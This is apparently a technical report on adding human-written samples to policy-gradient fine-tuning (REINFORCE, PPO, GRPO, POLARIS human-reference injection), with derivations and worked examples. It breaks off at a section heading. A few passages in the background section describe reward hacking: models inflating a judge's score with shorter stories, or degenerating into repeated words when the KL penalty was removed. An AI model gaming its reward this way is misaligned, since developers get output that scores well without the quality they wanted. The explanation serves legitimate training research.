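# Mixing human-written samples into policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models

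## Background: training a language model by imitation and by reward

Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of the later training of language models. The model writes answers to prompts, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Mixing in human-written samples means adding people's answers to the same updates, each with a weight that sets how strongly it affects the parameters. The technique combines training by imitation with training by reward, which usually happen one after the other.

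### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text stands so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

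$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Long answers have very small probabilities, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

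In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. Such a policy assigns a probability to any text, including text the model would never write in practice.

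### Imitation: teacher forcing

Take an answer $y^*$ that a person wrote. At each position, give the model the true preceding tokens and adjust the parameters so that the true next token becomes more likely. This is teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the given text:

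$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

For the three-token answer above, the loss is 4.6. If training raises the probability of every token to 0.5, the loss falls to 2.1. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that the use of true preceding tokens follows from maximising the likelihood of the text and writing that likelihood as a product over tokens, so it is not an extra design choice. Training with this loss on a set of selected answers is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

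Teacher forcing has a known weakness called exposure bias. The model is trained only to continue human text, so it isn't trained to continue its own text, mistakes included, as it must in use. The loss is also computed one token at a time and doesn't measure the quality of the answer as a whole. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) therefore classifies teacher forcing as word-level training and reinforcement learning as sequence-level training.

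### Reward: the policy gradient

The reward-based update starts from a text that the model has just written. Sample an answer $y$, obtain its reward $r$, subtract a baseline $b$, and move the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more likely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of algorithms REINFORCE and showed that their adjustments lie along the gradient of the expected reward.

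The reason takes only a few lines. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of that sum is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

That is an average over the model's own answers, so sampling a few of them gives an estimate of it. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number.

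The baseline, usually an average reward, reduces noise. If all rewards are positive, then without a baseline the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad, and noise obscures the useful differences between them. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. This average is zero because probabilities sum to one, so the model can only raise some by lowering others. The difference $r - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than the baseline.

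Teacher forcing moves the parameters along the same kind of gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares the two methods in a table. In supervised fine-tuning, the texts come from a dataset and the gradient has a coefficient of 1, whereas in the reward-based methods the model generates the texts and the coefficient comes from the reward.

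Training is on-policy when the model learns from texts that its current version sampled, and off-policy when the texts came from anywhere else. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of training on answers filtered for correctness. One sampled the answers from the initial model, and the other sampled them from the current model. The two performed about equally early on, while the current model was still nearly identical to the initial one, but later the on-policy version did clearly better. Human-written answers are fully off-policy, since no version of the model wrote them.

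### PPO and GRPO

Sampling answers is expensive, so practitioners like to take more than one gradient step on each batch, commonly one to four according to Lambert. After the first step the model has changed and the batch is already slightly off-policy. The standard correction is the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

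$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training proceeds. Multiplying the advantage by it corrects for the mismatch, but a ratio far from 1 can produce a ruinously large update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed PPO, which maximises a clipped version:

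$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

With the suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20 percent if its advantage is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient still applies and corrects it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

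PPO normally takes its baseline from a second network, about as large as the model, that predicts the reward to come. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores them against each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$, which goes into the clipped expression. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 answers per question. In a smaller example with four answers, if one earns a reward of 1 and three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the answer with reward 1 gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

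If all four fail, or all four succeed, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. When the scores are nearly tied, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences between them. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, even if the differences of 0.01 were only noise in the scoring.

### Where rewards come from

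For many tasks, only people can judge the quality of a text, and asking them to judge millions of samples is infeasible. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four texts, then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The language model was then trained with these predictions as its reward. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for adjusting style, and the team used 60,000 for summarisation.

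When an answer is either right or wrong, a checker can replace the reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the typical reward for mathematics, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise.

Stories have no known solution to check against, so developers increasingly use another language model, given written instructions, to score them. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to write short stories this way. Their judge model uses a rubric to award points for qualities such as character depth and narrative arc and deduct them for faults such as clichés, incoherence and mechanical errors.

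All of these are proxies for what the developers want, so training can raise the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. This is called reward hacking. With the story rubric, for example, a short text has fewer sentences in which the judge can find a fault, so it loses fewer points and can end up with an inflated score. Training on that score therefore favors shorter stories, even if they are worse. Rajendhran and colleagues saw this inflation and countered it by scaling down the reward for texts shorter than the prompt had asked for.

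### The KL penalty

The most common general defence is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty lowers the reward for an answer to which the current model assigns a much higher probability than the frozen one does, and $\beta$ scales the reduction. The original GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead of the reward, for the same purpose. Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a run without the penalty, in which the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text sounded. The model's continuations of a novel had turned into exclamation marks and strings such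 as "easily easily easily".

The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric, and the two directions behave quite differently. Averaged over the model's own answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the reverse KL:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

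In words: take texts that the model writes and ask how much less likely the frozen model finds them. The forward KL starts from texts that a target distribution $p$ produces, for example answers by people, and asks how much less likely the model finds those:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Only the last term depends on the parameters, and it is the cross-entropy loss from above. Teacher forcing on human texts therefore minimises the forward KL from the distribution of human texts to the model, as Lambert shows.

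Suppose a target splits evenly between comic and tragic stories, while the model writes comedies 99 percent of the time. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. As the model's share of tragedies shrinks towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 because it is averaged over the model's own texts, which hardly ever include tragedies. Reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking because it stays bounded when a model settles on one part of the target, and forward KL is called mass-covering.

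The KL penalty has recently become less common. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a set of slides that goes with his book, lists several 2026 training recipes without one, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In TMax, a recipe for models that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker, also omits the penalty. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. This gives little support for dropping the penalty when the reward is a judge's opinion of short stories.

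### Two meanings of "reference"

Papers in this area use the word "reference" for two unrelated things. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reference model is the frozen model used in the KL penalty. In *POLARIS*, the reference is a story by a human author, and Ziegler and colleagues likewise call human-written summaries "reference summaries". This report calls the first a *frozen model* and the second a *human sample*. A frozen model can assign a probability to any text, while a human sample is a single text, and the probability that its author would have written it is unknown.

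Human-written samples do not always earn a higher reward than the model's own. In the 2019 study, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human ones 96 percent of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick, and took the result as a sign that the labels did not measure the quality the researchers wanted.

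In their standard form, all these reward-based methods update the model using only texts it has generated itself, so the update includes no good text that the model does not already produce.

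## Treating a human-written text as a sample in the policy-gradient update

The REINFORCE update multiplies the gradient of a text's log-probability under the model by a weight for that text. Normally the text is a rollout, an answer sampled from the model being trained. A language model assigns a probability to any answer, so the formula also applies to an answer that a person wrote.

### The identity

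In the update $\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, replace the rollout $y$ with a human sample $y^*$, and write $w$ for whatever number takes the place of $r-b$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \alpha\, w \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) = -\alpha\, w\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss of teacher forcing. A policy-gradient step on a human sample is therefore a teacher-forcing step scaled by $w$. A weight of 1 gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a weight of 0 removes the text from the update. A negative weight would make the human text less likely, which is rarely the goal.

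The case $w = 1$ matches the coefficient of 1 in the *DeepSeekMath* table. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets this case as a reward of 1 with a baseline of 0, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) interprets it as a constant advantage of 1.

Before these papers, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues wrote out the same observation for a single token in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). A network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. In teacher forcing, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw scores is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the human's token and 0 elsewhere. In REINFORCE, the sampled token replaces the human's, and the whole expression is multiplied by $r - b$.

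Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the person wrote the third. Teacher forcing changes the tokens' scores by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9, times the step size. If the model had sampled the third token in an answer with an advantage of 0.5, the scores would change by −0.35, −0.1 and +0.45, times the same step size.

The identity holds for one step on one text, but it doesn't make the two kinds of training equivalent. *GFT* (2026) points out that the supervised gradient still averages over expert data rather than the current model's samples.

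### The combined objective and one training step

Training on rollouts and human samples together means maximising a sum:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim D}\left[w(x,y^*) \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

$D$ is a dataset of prompts with human samples, and the constant $\lambda$ weights the second term. Only the product $\lambda w$ affects the update, but keeping the two separate is convenient because $\lambda$ is the same for every human sample, while $w$ can differ from text to text.

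Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the case $w = 1$ as expected reward minus a constant times the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. In both forms the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

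They conclude that the two kinds of training fit into one loss "without intrinsic conflict". The sum is a valid objective, but on a particular prompt the two terms pull in opposite directions whenever the scorer rates some other answer above the human one. $\lambda$ then sets the trade-off between them.

One training step looks like this:

```
loss = 0
for each prompt x in the batch, with its human sample y_star:
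    y = sample an answer from the current model
    A = reward(x, y) - baseline(x)
    w = weight of the human sample     # 1, or a number based on its reward
    loss = loss - A * log_prob(y given x)
    loss = loss - lambda * w * log_prob(y_star given x)
take one gradient step on the loss, treating A and w as constants
```

The human sample adds little computation because the program only has to evaluate its probability, not generate it token by token like a rollout. If $w$ depends on a reward, the scorer also has to score the human sample.

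Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the model writes with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The third is the human-written sample, and it has weight 1. The model samples the first answer, which receives a reward of 0.2 against a baseline of 0.5, so its advantage is −0.3. Each answer has its own raw score, and $\lambda$ and the step size are both 1.

| | First answer (rollout) | Second answer | Third answer (human sample) |
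|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After a step on the rollout only | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| After a step on both | 0.761 | 0.181 | 0.058 |

The rollout alone lowers the first answer's probability by half a percentage point. Nearly all of that goes to the second answer, which nobody has scored, because the model already favoured it over the third. A negative advantage makes one answer less likely without indicating a better one. Adding the human sample makes the third answer almost six times as likely. The second answer also becomes more likely, because the step barely changes its logit while sharply reducing the first answer's. In a real model the answers share parameters, so training on one human text also affects the probability of similar texts.

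### Mixed losses before 2017

Ranzato and colleagues combined the two gradients because REINFORCE alone did not work for them. They were training small recurrent networks from scratch, with vocabularies of around 10,000 words, and a randomly initialised network has almost no chance of sampling a sentence that earns a useful reward. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore starts with ordinary teacher forcing. On one dataset, this reduces the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, from about 10,000 to 50.

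After that, MIXER combines human-written and sampled words within each sentence. For a sentence of $T$ words, the network learns the first $T - \Delta$ by teacher forcing and samples the last $\Delta$, with $\Delta$ typically two or three. REINFORCE then trains the sampled words on a reward for the whole sentence. After some passes through the data, $\Delta$ increases to two, then three times its initial value, and so on until the network samples every word and the likelihood term disappears. In terms of the identity, the human words have weight 1, the sampled words are weighted by their advantage, and the boundary between them moves toward the start of the sentence as training proceeds.

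The rewards measured overlap with a human text. Translation and image captioning used BLEU, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, and headline writing used ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. Compared with teacher forcing alone, MIXER raised the headline score from 13.01 to 16.22, translation from 17.74 to 20.73 and captions from 27.8 to 29.16. The gains were specific to the reward, as the MIXER headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 in BLEU, below the 8.16 from teacher forcing alone.

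Ranzato and colleagues also tried the mixed loss without the gradual schedule, but it was not enough to get training going from a random start. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the form of the schedule and to other settings such as the learning rate.

A simpler design keeps both terms throughout. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained a translation model by likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined it on

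$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{Mixed}} = 0.017 \cdot \mathcal{O}_{\text{ML}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{RL}}$$

where the first term is the log-likelihood of human translations and the second is the expected reward. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences that runs from 0 to 1, and the baseline was the mean over 15 sampled translations. The only reason they give for the likelihood term is "to further stabilize training". At 0.017 it is a light touch: a sampled translation that scores 0.1 above the mean has about six times the weight of the human one.

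This refinement raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. Wu and colleagues also combined eight French models and asked people to rate 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6. With refinement, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. They suspected, among other explanations, that BLEU did not match human judgments of quality, and they left the reward stage out of their experiments on Google's production data. The results compare the model before and after the mixed stage, so they can't separate the effect of the likelihood term from that of the reward.

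The same design appears elsewhere as a weighted average, $\gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{XENT}}$, where $L_{\text{XENT}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports that this design made summaries more readable.

### The 2017 dialogue model

In all of these systems, the reward compared a sampled text with a human one word by word. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) wanted a reward for open-ended conversation, where a good reply may share no words with the human one. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell human replies from generated ones, given the preceding dialogue. The reward for a generated reply was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it.

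The reply generator was first trained by teacher forcing on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, and the discriminator was trained on human and generated replies. Training then alternated between five discriminator updates, with human replies as positive examples and fresh generator samples as negative ones, and one generator update by REINFORCE. A separate network predicted the future reward, and its prediction served as the baseline.

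In the basic version, every token in a reply receives the same reward. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who answers a question about their name with "I am John" while the model answers "I don't know". The "I" is fine in both, but the model's reply gets a low reward, which lowers the probability of "I" along with the other tokens. Their refined version, REGS, scores each partial reply separately by sampling five completions and averaging the discriminator's scores for them.

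Both versions were unstable when trained with the reward alone. Perplexity rose sharply after a few hours, even though the generator had started from a model trained on human dialogue. Li and colleagues attribute this to the generator accidentally getting worse over a few batches. The discriminator can then recognise its replies almost perfectly, so they all earn very low rewards. The generator can't learn from those rewards what a good reply would be, and it is very unlikely to sample one by chance. Every sample is then in the same situation as the first answer in the table above, and training breaks down because the reward no longer distinguishes between samples.

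To fix this, Li and colleagues also updated the generator on human replies, and they proposed two ways to weight them. The simpler one gives every human reply a fixed reward of 1 or some other positive value. They note that this is the same as standard likelihood training (the identity with $w = 1$), so the generator alternates between the adversarial and likelihood objectives.

The alternative uses the discriminator's score for the human reply as the reward, but only if that score exceeds the baseline. Human replies then have different weights, none of them negative. It is unclear from the description whether the weight is the score itself or the score minus the baseline, as in the paper's REINFORCE formula. If it is the difference, the weight would usefully adjust to how well the discriminator separates human replies from generated ones. A discriminator that can't distinguish them scores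 everything about 0.5, so the difference is close to zero. When the generator has collapsed, human replies score near 1 and the baseline falls towards 0, so human replies get nearly full weight when the rollouts are no longer informative.

Li and colleagues compare the fixed-reward remedy to professor forcing, a rather different method. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) trained a discriminator on a network's internal states to detect whether the network was processing a human text or continuing its own. The network learned to fool the discriminator while still maximising the likelihood of human texts. Like Li and colleagues, Lamb and colleagues had to deal with a discriminator that became too good. They stopped updating it whenever its accuracy passed 99 percent, whereas Li and colleagues added human texts to the generator's training.

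Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier and measured how often it labeled a model's replies as human, where 0.5 would mean the classifier did no better than chance. The likelihood-trained model scored 0.049 when it always chose the most probable word. Adversarial training scored 0.080 in the basic version and 0.098 with REGS. Random sampling from the likelihood-trained model scored far higher, at 0.372. Many of those replies were incoherent, and a second classifier had trouble telling them from randomly chosen human replies, so incoherent replies can evidently score well on this measure.

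The human evaluation is more convincing. It compared the adversarial model with an earlier system that selected replies by their mutual information with the message, using 200 items with three judges each. The judges preferred the adversarial model's single replies in 62 percent of cases and the earlier system's in 18 percent. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72 and 10 percent. In preliminary translation experiments, the same training brought no clear gain.

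None of these numbers measures the remedy's effect. The tables contain no adversarial run without human replies, no comparison of the two weightings, and no run with the same amount of extra likelihood training but no discriminator. The pseudocode includes a teacher-forcing update in every generator step but doesn't specify its weight. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li's doctoral dissertation, reprints the results without the passage on teacher forcing and adds no ablation.

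The missing comparison matters because the human replies carried a lot of weight in the update. The discriminator's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a rollout's advantage can hardly exceed 1 in magnitude, and a human reply with a fixed reward of 1 weighs at least as much as nearly any rollout. The first remedy therefore relies heavily on imitation, whereas Google's coefficient of 0.017 gave imitation little weight. The support for this remedy is a plausible explanation and the researchers' own report that training failed without it.

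### What people call it

"Weighted teacher forcing" is a description, not an established name. Li and colleagues head the passage "Teacher Forcing". Ranzato and colleagues refer to a hybrid loss, and Wu and colleagues refer to a mixed objective. Lv and colleagues call their algorithm, which switches between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Hybrid Post-Training. *SRFT* (2025) has "single-stage" in its subtitle because it replaces the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with one stage.

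*Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (2026) uses the given answers as references and weights each token separately, so that tokens important to the reasoning count more than routine ones. *Think2Listen* (2026), which is about models that answer questions about audio, adds demonstrations whose final answer is known to be correct when all of the model's own attempts at a question have failed. It calls this "verified teacher supervision", where the "teacher" is the source of the demonstrations and is unrelated to teacher forcing. Its loss also includes a KL penalty. Much of this recent work takes its demonstrations from a stronger model instead of from people. The algebra is the same, but a stronger model's probabilities are in principle available, while a human author's are not.

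To train the short-story model in *POLARIS*, Rajendhran and colleagues insert a human story into each GRPO group. They call this "human-reference injection" and also describe it as a "biased demonstration-augmented GRPO update".

### Why the update is biased, and why that can be the intention

An estimate of the reward gradient is unbiased if, averaged over many samples, it equals the gradient of the expected reward. REINFORCE's estimate is unbiased because its samples come from the model. Correcting for a human-written sample requires an importance ratio, which depends on the author's probability of writing the text. That probability is unknown, and using the sample without the ratio biases the estimate.

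If every possible answer earns a reward of exactly 1, nothing the model does can change the expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. Updates from the model's own rollouts cancel on average, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Updates from human samples don't cancel, so the same constant reward produces the full imitation gradient. The fixed reward of 1 in the dialogue work therefore doesn't rate individual replies, and the information comes from the choice of texts.

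One can still read teacher forcing as reinforcement learning, though for a peculiar reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites its gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The reward is 1 for reproducing the human text exactly and 0 for anything else, and it is multiplied by the inverse of the text's probability. In the three-answer example the multiplier is 100, which compensates for the model sampling the human answer only once in a hundred tries. The paper attributes the weaker generalisation of supervised fine-tuning to this multiplier, since it becomes enormous for texts to which the model assigns low probability. But by the formula from 2015, the push on any token's raw score can't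 exceed the weight $w$, however improbable the token, although improbable tokens do receive larger pushes than probable ones.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the same reward differently, using the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ to show that supervised fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected exact-match reward. In both derivations, the human term has its own reward, which may not agree with the scorer's.

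The combined update is a biased estimate of the reward gradient, but with fixed weights it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$, the sum of the two terms. The bias is a problem only if the developer wants to maximise the reward alone rather than $J$.

A case with two answers shows what maximising $J$ leads to. The scorer gives answer A a reward higher by $\Delta$ than answer B, and people always write B. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes B. Up to a constant, the objective with $w = 1$ is

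$$J(p) = \Delta\,(1-p) + \lambda \log p$$

which is largest at $p = \lambda / \Delta$, provided $\lambda$ is smaller than $\Delta$. Maximising the reward alone would drive $p$ to zero. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the model goes on writing the human answer 10 percent of the time. The expected reward that it gives up is $\Delta \cdot p$, which equals $\lambda$ however large the gap is. In this simple setting $\lambda$ is thus the most reward that the human term can cost.

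If the scorer is right about A, that reward is wasted. If A scores well because of a flaw in the scorer, the human term has kept some probability on an answer that training on the scorer alone would have eliminated. This conflict hardly arose in Google's translation system, because GLEU gives the human translation a perfect score and both terms therefore favour the same text. It is more of a concern with a discriminator or a judge model, which may well score a person's text below the model's own. A fixed weight on the human term still pushes the model towards the person's text in that case.

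## Weighting the human text by its reward within a group of samples

GRPO can replace the fixed weight on a human text with one based on its reward, because it already turns rewards into weights by comparing the answers in a group. Adding the human text to the group and scoring it with the same judge gives it an advantage, calculated as for any other answer. The most direct version of this is human-reference injection, which Rajendhran and colleagues used to train their story-writing model.

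### How the injection works

The training data are 1,388 short stories of at most 4,000 words each, written by 431 authors and taken from 100 purchased anthologies. Published stories don't come with prompts, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one for each story. It also wrote a reasoning trace for each, since the model in training reasons before it writes. Each "human" sample in the update therefore consists of Gemini's trace followed by the human-written story.

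For each prompt, the model writes five stories, and the human story becomes the sixth member of the group. Gemini 3 Flash scores all six with the rubric, on a scale from −159 to 108. A program divides the score by 108, subtracts penalties for repetition, wrong length and near-empty output, and applies the length factor that stops short stories from profiting. The rollouts get the usual GRPO advantages, and the human story gets

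$$A^* = \alpha_t\, \frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r^*$ is its reward. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the five rollouts alone, and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The factor $\alpha_t$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps and stays at 0.4 for the rest of the 160.

All six texts then go through PPO's clipped expression. Rajendhran and colleagues deliberately do not correct for the sixth being human-written, so its ratio starts at 1, as a rollout's does. At that point, its gradient equals that of teacher forcing weighted by $A^*$. They also switch off the KL penalty, so no term in the objective keeps the model close to a frozen copy.

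The weight adjusts to the model's progress without a schedule. On prompts asking for up to 4,000 words, the evaluation judge gave the untrained model's stories an average of about 35 points on the rubric, the finished model's 57 and the human stories 68. Ignoring the penalties, the human stories' lead in reward shrinks from about 0.31 to 0.10. If the rollouts' standard deviation were 0.1 throughout, the full weight on a typical human story would fall from about 1.2 to 0.4.

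### In or out of the statistics

Suppose the five rollouts have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the human story has a reward of 0.9. The rollouts' rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.141. Including the human story raises the mean to 0.483 and the standard deviation to 0.227.

| Text | Reward | Advantage, human story left out of the statistics | Advantage, human story counted in |
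|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1 | 0.2 | −1.41 | −1.25 |
| Rollout 2 | 0.3 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| Rollout 3 | 0.4 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| Rollout 4 | 0.5 | +0.71 | +0.07 |
| Rollout 5 | 0.6 | +1.41 | +0.51 |
| Human story | 0.9 | +3.54 (+1.41 after the factor of 0.4) | +1.84 |

When the human story is left out of the group statistics, the rollouts get the advantages that plain GRPO would give a group of five. The human story adds its own term to the update, and after the factor of 0.4 its weight happens to equal the best rollout's. Including the human story in the statistics raises the mean that the rollouts are compared with. The middle rollout's advantage becomes negative, the second-best's falls almost to zero, and the five rollouts' advantages sum to −1.84, which offsets the human story's +1.84. On the whole, this update moves the model away from its own answers, including fairly good ones.

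Rajendhran and colleagues inject a human story because the rollouts can score more and more alike as training goes on, which slows learning. They describe the story as an anchor that maintains the variance of rewards within the group. However, their formula doesn't do this for the rollouts, because the human reward never enters $\mu$ or $\sigma$. If five rollouts get the same score from the judge, they still do after the injection. In that case, the teacher-forcing term keeps the model learning, since it grows as $\sigma$ shrinks.

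### When the rollouts score alike

That growth has no sensible limit. If the human reward stays at 0.9 and the rollout mean at 0.4, but the rollout rewards narrow to 0.39, 0.395, 0.40, 0.405 and 0.41, the human story's lead is still 0.5, yet its weight rises from 1.41 to 28.3. If all five rollouts tie, only $\epsilon$ remains in the denominator and the weight is 200,000. Five empty outputs would produce such a tie, since they all incur the same penalties.

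Clipping does not limit the first step, because it takes effect only after the ratio has moved away from 1. Many training programs cap the size of the overall gradient, which would prevent a ruinous step. But the cap shrinks every text's contribution by the same factor, so a single human story could still outweigh the other 47 texts in a batch of eight groups.

Counting the human story in the statistics removes this hazard. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when answers are either right or wrong, a right one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the group. A single right answer in a group of six therefore gets $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, which is also the maximum for any member of a group that size, whatever the rewards. In the near-tie above, the human story would get 2.23.

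The drawback is that the size of the human story's lead now hardly affects its weight. If five rollouts tie at 0.89 and the human story earns 0.90, the story still gets a weight of 2.24, and each rollout gets −0.45 for scoring 0.01 lower.

Noise in the judge's scores probably limits the hazard for ordinary stories. Rajendhran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score 20 stories three times each on an earlier version of the rubric, and the scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, or about 0.08 in reward. If the training judge is about as noisy, five equally good stories would rarely score within a hundredth of each other. With a standard deviation of 0.08, a lead of 0.5 gives a weight of 2.5, which is large but not absurd. The hazard is greatest where the scores have no noise, as with the penalties for empty output. Rajendhran and colleagues do not report how large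 the weights became.

### When the human story scores below the rollouts

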